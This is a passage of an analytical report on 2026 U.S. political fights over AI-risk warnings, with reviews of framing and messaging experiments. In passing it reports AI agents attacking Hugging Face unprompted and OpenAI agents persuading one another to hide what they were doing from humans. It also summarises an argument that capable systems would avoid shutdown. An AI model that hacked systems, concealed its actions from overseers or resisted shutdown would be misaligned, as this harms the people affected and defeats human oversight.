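| 14 | Vance | The companies' request for regulation is like a "Trojan horse" | Attack on character |
| About 14 | Sacks | The companies can slow down without "anyone else's permission" | Other cause |
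| About 14 | Sacks | They want to suspend antitrust law and "form a cartel" | Attack on the remedy |
| About 14 | Sacks | Their motive is not "purely altruistic" | Attack on character |
| About 14 | Defense Department | "Americanism, not effective altruism" | Attack on character |
| 14–18 | Sacks | The danger is a hoax, and an "orchestrated media campaign" is meant to alarm the public | Denial; attack on character |

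More than half of the entries are attacks on character, although dividing the statements differently would change the count. Coxon was hard to attack this way because he had given up his shares. The Defense Department's slogan divides people into loyal Americans and followers of a foreign-sounding philosophy. It makes no claim about AI, so nobody can rebut it with evidence about what AI systems do.

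Trump denied the danger outright, and Sacks echoed the "hoax" line at a Politico event later that week, according to the L.A. Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*. Other allies did not go that far. Vance admitted AI had risks on the day Trump called them a hoax, and Johnson said the government also had to make sure the models were safe. In his earlier remark about permission, Sacks said he would support a company slowing down if it found its own unreleased models "scary enough." This moved the blame from a race that no company can leave on its own to each company's decisions.

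Trump's posts were also hard to reconcile with one another. He called the danger imaginary, but boasted that his administration had stopped people in AI from doing bad things and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over their companies. CBS News could not tell which rules he meant. In June he had set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine the most capable models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

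A defender of the president could coherently answer that criminals with AI are a real danger and rebellious machines are not. But the Hugging Face incident fits neither category well, because agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

Trump and Vance also disagreed about the chief executives' motives. Trump asked why they would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took Vance to mean that large firms hoped for terms that would favour them over competitors. Rules that crippled the large firms would be unlikely to give them that advantage.

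Calling the warnings a hoax is a form of frame amplification, because it applied to AI a claim Trump's supporters had heard for years, that experts and Democrats invent dangers to damage him. He blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared their "AI Hoax" to a "Global Warming Scam", according to the same L.A. Times column. This made the issue more partisan. It also gave the warnings a great deal of publicity, since people who had missed Coxon's posts could now hear about them from the president.

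### The opponents' better arguments

Besides his slogans, Sacks made the serious argument that a company that believes its next model is too dangerous can already hold it back, without a new law or anyone's approval. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no developer had named a model it would delay by the time Vance made his remark.

Amodei can reply that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't, so the danger to the public hardly falls. This is a good reason to coordinate the pace of development, but it does not excuse a company from precautions it can take alone. Anthropic conceded this when it let in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors.

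The antitrust objection is also strong. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer, because they can use such agreements to raise prices and keep out newcomers. Senator Ted Cruz had described AI as "a catastrophic risk", yet he opposed waiving some of these rules. "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't," he told a hearing. Someone can therefore share much of Amodei's diagnosis and still reject part of his remedy. A waiver limited to safety standards might satisfy some critics, but an agreement to limit the pace of progress is much closer to an ordinary cartel.

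Sacks also argued that the companies wanted a regulator's approval in place of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for the damage their products do. A company that passed an official test could cite it in court. But courts award damages after the harm, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Liability is therefore a better deterrent against ordinary accidents than against the disasters Amodei described.

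Johnson's argument about China was mainly an answer to Sanders, because Sanders wanted a pause and Amodei had rejected one. It still has some force against pacing, since any slowdown gives a rival time to catch up. How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought American companies were far enough ahead to accept some delay. Trump also boasted that the United States was leading China, which weakens the claim that it has no time to slow down.

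Trump's claim that only China was happy about the campaign also conflicts with what Chinese officials said. A foreign ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper that Alberto quoted, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of the governance of AI. This applies the capture frame to a country and closely resembles what Sacks said about a cartel. But China's spy chief did warn of danger from AI, saying on September 14 that it could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

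### Critics who accepted the danger and distrusted the messengers

Evan Greer, director of the digital rights campaign group Fight for the Future, said that people couldn't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but should believe the developers' warning that the technology is dangerous. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to avoid rules that would entrench the largest companies or undermine open-source models. She dismissed China as a "boogeyman" that technology lobbyists had used for more than a decade, according to TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*.

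Greer shared Vance's suspicion of the companies. He concluded that the government should be careful about regulating, while she concluded that it should regulate without letting the companies write the rules. In the same week, Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) criticised Trump for seeing no need for regulation and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

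Similar views brought together people who agree on little else. On September 15 Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, attended the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Bannon told Americans not to trust "anything" AI oligarchs said. He also attacked the framing of AI as a race from the right, mocking the idea that anyone who opposes developing AI at full speed wants America to lose to China.

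Pete Pachal, an AI consultant and the founder of The Media Copilot, took the less common position of supporting a slowdown without believing that AI would cause human extinction. He told TechRadar by email that he didn't "buy the extinction story" because he thought society would not simply give in, but he was worried that OpenAI's agents had talked one another out of telling humans what they were doing. Amodei had made it easier for people with views like Pachal's to agree with him by basing his case on accelerating AI progress and a recent incident rather than on human extinction.

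### The accord and the new name

On September 29, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Brockman was one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned for lighter regulation.

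Each company promised four layers of control: it would monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord was voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it did not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

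Some of the accord's wording resembles Amodei's. The signatories agreed to monitor the "alignment" of their models and to ensure that these "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That promise makes little sense unless models might do such things. Trump had therefore signed precautions against a danger he had recently called a hoax, though he could still argue that hacking is far less serious than destroying humanity.

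The division of responsibility was closer to Sacks's view. The signatories said that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They accepted no limit on the pace of development and conceded only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord "a start". Huang, who had taken Trump's call on stage two weeks earlier, said that safety "is how trust is earned". Trump described the pact as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

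On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he wanted to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The order praises AI's "promise" and "limitless opportunities". Coxon and Sanders had used nearly the same word, "superintelligence", as a warning. Like most researchers, they use it to mean a machine far more capable than people, which nobody had yet built.

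Trump defined the new term "Super Intelligence" to cover everything the government already called artificial intelligence, so it may now officially include spam filters. This could make his opponents' proposals sound absurd. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and leave ordinary software alone, but an official who followed the order could describe his bill as a ban on all AI. Trump may not have intended this effect, and it would depend on people adopting the new name.

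On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. Its stated purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". But Crowell & Moring wrote that its members would also consult public interest groups and religious organisations, and report within 120 days on AI's risks as well as its opportunities. The report was therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

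The administration thus continued to describe AI as a race, while adopting some of its opponents' vocabulary. It also changed its policy slightly. Outside auditors were a weaker version of the evaluators Amodei wanted, and in late September the White House agreed to an incident hotline with China, a small step towards international coordination. The main thing it refused was any binding limit on how fast companies could build.

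### Congress and the second essay

Concern in Congress crossed party lines. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on legislation against catastrophic risks, including the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would put government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for agents, according to the L.A. Times. Cruz and another Republican senator, Josh Hawley, also wanted Congress to act, but Johnson, who controls what reaches the House floor, did not. By the end of November, Congress still had not passed a law on the subject.

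Amodei returned to the subject that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most capable systems more generally. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he credited the White House accord with advocating similar steps, although Trump's posts about him had been unfriendly.

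Amodei also wrote that it was wrong to picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", because the size of the risk depends on the choices people make. He was rejecting a memorable image from the September warnings. Coxon had accused the companies of gambling, and Anthropic's Jack Clark had told Fox News that the country should not "roll the dice on some kind of accident". Amodei's view suited a company that intended to keep building, because it implied that developers could reduce the risk by taking more care, without stopping.

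Some people who fear AI found Amodei's caution inadequate. On December 2 the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence so that it could set a good example, and that this encouraged others to race too. He also complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that careful work could make the risks very small. Trump's allies, by contrast, treated Amodei's caution as a trick.

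### Separating the warnings from the incidents

The dates can correct some simple accounts of the episode. Sacks and his co-hosts were calling the alarm manufactured before Trump's "hoax" posts, so Trump did not originate that charge. Democrats such as Obama and Clinton were urging action before Amodei published his essay. The dates also reveal a tactic that a keyword count would miss, because Coxon's warning and Trump's celebration both used the term "super intelligence."

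It is much harder to say why the warnings received so much attention. Coxon was not the first employee to leave a leading company over safety, and earlier resignations had not drawn in the president. Sacks had made much the same accusation in response to Clark's October 2025 speech, but no comparable dispute followed in Congress.

The most obvious difference is that AI agents had since broken into real computer systems, which suggests that the incidents mattered a great deal. But Coxon reached far more people than Clark had, rival executives supported Amodei, and an election was eight weeks away. Alberto added that AI had recently solved a famous mathematical problem about the motion of fluids, which gave people another reason to take its power seriously. Any of these differences could have contributed, and there is no way to know how people would have responded to Coxon's resignation without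 the break-in at Hugging Face.

A Quinnipiac University poll reported at the end of September found that 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Gallup's 2025 poll, which found 80 percent in favour of safety rules, and the November 2026 exit poll used different questions, so the gap between 80 and 71 percent is not evidence that Trump had persuaded anyone.

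Even a pollster who had asked the same question in August and October could have measured only the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Many people learned of Coxon's warning and the summer's break-ins from the same news report. To find out what the warning added, a researcher would have to show it to some people and not to others.

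## Experiments on what frames do to opinion

In a framing experiment, researchers recruit volunteers, usually through an online panel, and a computer assigns each of them to a group at random. One group reads a text that uses the frame, which is the treatment. The control group reads something unrelated or nothing at all. Everyone then answers the same questions, and the researchers compare the averages:

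effect = *Ȳ*(treatment) − *Ȳ*(control)

Here *Ȳ* is a group's average answer. Because the texts are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same mix of Democrats, worriers and people who follow the news closely. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the text probably caused the difference, a conclusion that keyword counts and exit polls can't support.

An experiment's conclusion covers only the comparison the researchers made and the questions they asked. If the control group reads nothing, for example, the result combines the effect of the frame with that of reading anything about AI. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested texts and pictures in a nationally representative survey, asking about developing, funding and banning AI. A text could make someone more anxious about AI without changing their mind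 on any of these.

### Two versions of the distraction claim

Critics of the extinction frame often argue that it distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim has two versions:

- **Individual concern.** People who hear that AI may wipe out humanity become less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
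- **Agendas and money.** Newspapers, legislatures, regulators and funders that take up extinction spend less time and money on present harms than they otherwise would.

Many critics seem to mean the second. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed their argument from articles and interviews. According to this argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer the public conversation towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for machines that don't exist yet. All four effects concern institutions or the people who run them, not the worries of ordinary people.

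Either version can be true without the other. A legislative committee with time for ten hearings on AI a year could drop two on biased policing to make room for superintelligence, even if its members were as worried about biased policing as ever. Conversely, voters could lose interest in bias while a regulator with a legal duty to prevent discrimination carried on as before.

### The test of individual concern

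In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first version with 10,800 people. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology and let nobody take part twice.

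In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of an article. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

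In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question, which they call capability, mixed up how probable a harm is with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three measures.

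Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also report p-values adjusted upwards to allow for this. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed participants' ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
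|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
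| Impact: immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a modest but fairly clear effect. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the effects on participants' views of those risks would be negative, but six of the seven are positive.

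The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact of immediate risks in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The fall was probably due to chance, but the third experiment had no British participants, and Britons may have reacted differently.

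A result that isn't significant doesn't rule out a real effect. But the effect sizes and unadjusted p-values suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the third experiment's ten-point scales is unlikely, and a distraction that small would hardly justify the critics' alarm.

The increase of 0.18 in the first experiment suggests that the safety camp's warnings may slightly help the ethics camp instead of distracting from its concerns. Perhaps any frightening news about AI makes the technology seem more dangerous in general. The evidence is weak, because the effect shrank in the third experiment and was no longer significant after the adjustment.

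Whatever they had read, participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this means a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than bias and misinformation. Some participants probably let their doubts about whether a catastrophe would happen affect their ratings of how bad it would be. The ratings are therefore better evidence of a general level of worry than of considered judgements.

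Ratings also don't make participants choose between dangers, as a newspaper must when it picks its lead story. A participant can give both a nine. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks, which is a better measure of priorities, but they used the ratings to judge the distraction claim.

Some readers drew stronger conclusions than the evidence supports. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treated the finding as proof that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". She and Gilardi measured alertness, but none of their participants had to set an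 agenda or divide a budget, so the experiments can't show how an institution would behave.

### The record on agendas and money

Researchers cannot randomly assign legislatures or foundations to hear about extinction, so evidence on the second version of the claim has to come from what institutions have done. That evidence is mixed so far.

The 2023 Bletchley summit is a good example for the critics because its agenda centred on extreme risks. California's bill SB 1047 did not cover bias either. But a legislature can pass separate bills on different dangers, and Kamala Harris used the attention around Bletchley to speak about harms to individuals.

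News coverage fits the distraction claim less well. Ryazanov and colleagues found that broad threats and particular misuses such as fraud both made up a larger share of the alarming sentences after ChatGPT's launch, so journalists did not simply replace one kind of warning with the other. However, ChatGPT could have increased both shares, which may have hidden some crowding out.

In 2025, governments gave much less official weight to present harms while also moving away from the extinction frame. Peter Kyle excluded bias from the renamed British institute's focus, and the Trump administration wanted to delete references to misinformation and diversity from the federal risk framework. Concern about security and competition is a more plausible cause of both moves than fear of extinction.

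A critic could reply that the damage came earlier, because years of talk about future machines had made it easy for officials to treat bias as less important. Checking this would require knowing what the same officials would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction. A researcher could partly test it by comparing similar institutions that took up the subject at different times.

None of these cases is about money. Swoboda and colleagues raise the possibility that greater investment in AI could pay for work on both future and current problems. Grant records would be more useful, because they would show whether a foundation that began to fund research on extinction took the money from its budget for present harms or spent it in addition to that budget.

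### FrameWorks and the present-harms frame

Supporters of the present-harms frame have their own experiments. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested 32 short messages on 7,867 American adults in three rounds of surveys. FrameWorks is a nonprofit that advises advocates on how to talk about social issues, and it wanted messages that would help people understand bias in AI and support rules against that bias.

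Participants had to keep the message on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering, while a control group went straight to the questions. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the effects the institute published, as percentage changes from the control group's score.

| Message | Belief measured | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | about −3% for each version |
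| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +2.8% to +7.2% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
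| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

These changes are small. If the control group's score were 60, an increase of 6.5 percent would be about four points out of 100. The most interesting comparison is between the two "echo" messages, because they share much of their wording. The echo metaphor had little effect without the added claim that a few powerful people have most of the control. This agrees with Ketelaars's finding that frames resonate more when they blame someone specific, although "the powerful" is not very specific.

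The published effects probably overstate how well the messages work. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, the researchers could make about 160 comparisons, and about eight of those would reach the 5 percent threshold by chance if no message had any effect. The FrameWorks Institute does not describe an adjustment for this like the one Hoes and Gilardi made. It also published figures mainly for the messages it recommends, whose results are the most likely to have been inflated by chance.

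The larger gap is in the results on policy. Participants said whether they would support letting citizens sue companies whose AI products cause harm, and whether developers should have to publish two independent audits of their training data. But the institute published effects only on beliefs about how AI works and whom it hurts. These don't show whether people who learn that AI can echo the interests of the powerful then want a law about it.

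The data are also older than the publication date suggests. According to the FrameWorks Institute, the surveys ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT existed. But the institute also says that discussion groups held in August 2023 helped refine the survey messages, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Whether the surveys ran before or after those groups met, the participants had not yet heard of AI agents breaking into a company's servers.

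In its recommendations, the FrameWorks Institute goes beyond explaining bias and advises advocates to say that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", partly to calm people who fear that AI will take over. It argues that people can concentrate on what they can control once their existential fears have receded. This is close to the first version of the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this reassurance may be unnecessary, since their participants stayed worried about immediate harms after reading about existential ones.

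The advice also answers an argument that researchers who fear extinction mostly don't make. In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the case for extinction risk, people struggle to specify what they want a system to do, and a capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. This argument doesn't require the system to be conscious, so someone reassured because AI has no awareness may have been reassured for a poor reason, whether or not the fear was justified.

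The evidence that the message reassures anyone is also thin. It comes from 50 short interviews, discussion groups with 36 people, and a pilot survey of 250. In the pilot, everyone answered questions, read one of five definitions of AI, and answered the questions again. There was no control group, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of thinking about the same questions twice. The FrameWorks Institute acknowledges that telling people AI lacks human awareness may strengthen their belief that it is objective.

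### When people hear both sides

Hoes and Gilardi gave each group one kind of message, as did FrameWorks. Outside experiments, people rarely hear only one kind. Someone who read Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 could have heard President Trump call it a hoax within the week, and then heard both claims many more times. A person whose opinion moves a quarter of a point after reading five headlines may also move back within days.

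Testing a frame against its rival takes four groups. One reads frame A, one reads frame B, one reads both and one reads neither. The effect of A on people who have also heard B is then

*Ȳ*(A and B) − *Ȳ*(B),

and the researcher can compare it with the effect of A alone, *Ȳ*(A) − *Ȳ*(neither). Suppose that average concern about AI is 50 out of 100 among people who read nothing, 58 among those who read a warning, 46 among those who read that the warning is a hoax, and 49 among those who read both. By itself the warning adds eight points. Against the reply it adds three, and the two messages together leave people slightly less concerned than if both sides had kept quiet. A one-sided experiment would have found only the eight.

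Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied competition between frames in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They ran experiments on adults' and college students' opinions about how to manage urban growth and whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally, varying which sides people heard, how strong the arguments were and how often they appeared. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it. Chong and Druckman had other people judge the strength of the arguments beforehand, which avoids the circularity of calling a frame strong because it won.

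If the same holds for AI, a super PAC can't make a weak argument persuasive by buying more airtime. That is far from certain, because people in an experiment hear an argument only a few times, while a campaign lasts months. Town planning also has little in common with human extinction, which nobody has experienced and many people have never thought about.

Some researchers have included rival frames in experiments on AI. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. The conditions used tweets that presented the generators' output as real art, tweets about artists' concerns, tweets about artists' outrage, and a set of tweets with competing interpretations. The larger studies of extinction and bias had no condition like the last one. But the results can't stand in for a test of the extinction frame, because arguing about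 whether a machine can make art is different from deciding whether to believe a warning that its makers might profit from.

Such a test would be harder to run now than in early 2024. Many people in any control group would already have heard about Coxon's warning and at least one reply to it, so the experiment would measure the effect of an additional warning rather than the first. A small effect could mean that the frame is weak or that it had already persuaded everyone it was going to.

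An experiment also makes people read things they would normally skip. In a survey, the interviewee who told Anthis and colleagues that he tuned out at words like "catastrophic" would have to look at the headline before moving on, and his answer would count towards the headline's average effect. Researchers can address this by letting some participants choose what to read, and by asking everyone again a few weeks later to see which effects last.

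They would also need to report the results by party. A reply from Trump might lower concern among Republicans and raise it among Democrats, and averaging the two groups could make it look as if nobody had changed their mind.

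## Tests of which messages move people to act

Campaigners want to know which warnings change people's opinions and which get them to act, for example by signing a petition or joining a group. Two research teams, one in the United States and one in Britain, have compared many warnings to find out. In both countries, the warning about human extinction came last.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

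For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

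Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had middling results. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and, above all, extinction.

In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second to last among the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although their abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

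With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can also distort its theme's average. People disliked the mental-health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" so much that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero, the midpoint. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme matters more than style, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were presented. That may be right, but three messages are a small sample of the possible messages about extinction.

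### How choices become a score

The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions with four messages apiece, so each of the 18 messages appeared an average of about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times across the whole sample.

Unlike the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi used, this method forces people to choose, because nobody can call all four messages the best.

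The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

Suppose 100 people each answer one question containing the same four messages. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Message about | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100 | 40 | 15 | +0.25 |
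| Children | 100 | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 100 | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 100 | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |

The scores add up to zero, as they always do when each message appears equally often, because each question produces one "most" and one "least". So some messages must score below zero, however good they all are.

A message with a negative score may still persuade people, because the scores only compare the four messages with each other. For example, 20 percent of people might sign a petition after reading nothing, 32 percent after the jobs message, 31 percent after the one on children, 28 percent after the one on weapons and 27 percent after the one on extinction. People comparing the four side by side could easily produce the table above. The extinction message would come last even though it raised the number of signatures by more than a third. The same table could also come from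 four messages that persuade nobody to sign.

Telling these cases apart requires a control group, which a MaxDiff survey doesn't have. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people take action, but they recorded which messages people preferred, not whether they signed petitions or sent letters. Their data support the claim that these three extinction messages appealed to most people less than the alternatives did, but not the broader conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public."

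### Three explanations for extinction's low rank

Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why the extinction frame is weak. They call applying these ideas to AI "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence for it. A ranking of messages does not test any of these ideas, although some details of the ranking fit one better than another.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. But this doesn't easily explain the results for other themes. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people in large numbers, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. Death also didn't drive people away from the subject of AI and children. In focus groups, they kept returning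 to two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. A defender of the theory could answer that people avoid thinking about their *own* death. An experiment could test this by describing the same disaster with and without the reader among the victims.

Another possible cause is a poor grasp of exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every few months soon becomes enormous, and most people underestimate how soon. Someone who makes this mistake may find it absurd that AI could go from writing emails to escaping control within a few years. To test this, researchers could measure how well each participant estimates such growth and check whether those who estimate it well respond more to extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure this ability. The explanation is also only partial, since a person can understand doubling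 and still doubt that AI will keep improving that way.

The third idea is the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it with themselves. This fits the high rank of messages about jobs and children, and it resembles the "fit with experience" that Benford and Snow thought made frames resonate. But people aged 65 and over, many of them presumably retired, were among those who responded most strongly to messages about jobs, and messages about children came second among people without children. These respondents may have been thinking of relatives, or people may care about dangers that won't affect them personally.

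A simpler possibility is that many people don't believe the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Campaigners need better evidence if their audience doesn't believe them, but a different way of talking if their audience fears death or feels no personal connection to the risk. The ranking can't show which of these problems campaigners face.

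Trippenbach and colleagues also compared Google searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025 along with searches for "AI suicide", when newspapers covered Adam Raine's death. The timing suggests the story made some people think about regulation. But Google Trends shows searches relative to the busiest point on the chart, so a surge in one term can make the others look flat. People may also search for a news story out of curiosity. Trippenbach and colleagues call this evidence "illustrative but limited".

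### The Social Change Lab's trial

The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial with 3,467 people in Britain. The topics included environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the Lab reported that environmental harm was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Jobs, the concern people raised most often without prompting, "ranked much lower", and extinction came last.

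A second-hand summary posted online gives scores on an index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. It also reports that over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The Lab's article confirms the number of participants, which messages ranked first and last, and the weaker result for jobs, but it does not give the scores or the method behind them.

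The significance of the extinction argument's score of 14 depends on what zero means. The environmental argument scored exactly 100, which suggests that the Lab rescaled the results to set the best argument at 100. If zero represents people who read no argument, then reading about extinction increased willingness to act by about a seventh as much as reading about the environment did. If zero represents no willingness at all, the environmental argument left people about seven times as willing to act as the extinction argument did. The first interpretation is more plausible, because a few minutes of reading seems unlikely to make that much difference. Under either interpretation, the index doesn't show how large the environmental argument's effect was, since a score of 100 could represent a gain of 20 percentage points or of two.

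The petition figure has a similar gap. A quarter of participants actually signed, which is more impressive than promising to sign, but this is evidence for the messages only if fewer would have signed without them. Campaigners need to compare the signing rate for each argument with the rate in a control group.

The order in the middle of the list is also probably uncertain. If each person read one argument and the Lab had a control group of equal size, each group contained about 290 people. With around a quarter of people signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a large gap between the first argument and the last, but too small to show with confidence which of two adjacent arguments did better.

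Research on climate messages suggests that the real differences between messages may be small. Voelkel (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them affected several attitudes by one to four percentage points. Earlier attempts to replicate three of the most cited strategies had found only limited evidence that those strategies were persuasive. Researchers have studied AI messages for a much shorter time, so a single trial of AI messages deserves at least as much caution.

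The Lab also reported that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This doesn't show that anger led people to act, because the Lab could randomly assign people to read about data centres but not to feel angry. People already inclined to protest may have been angrier to begin with.

### Jobs in America and jobs in Britain

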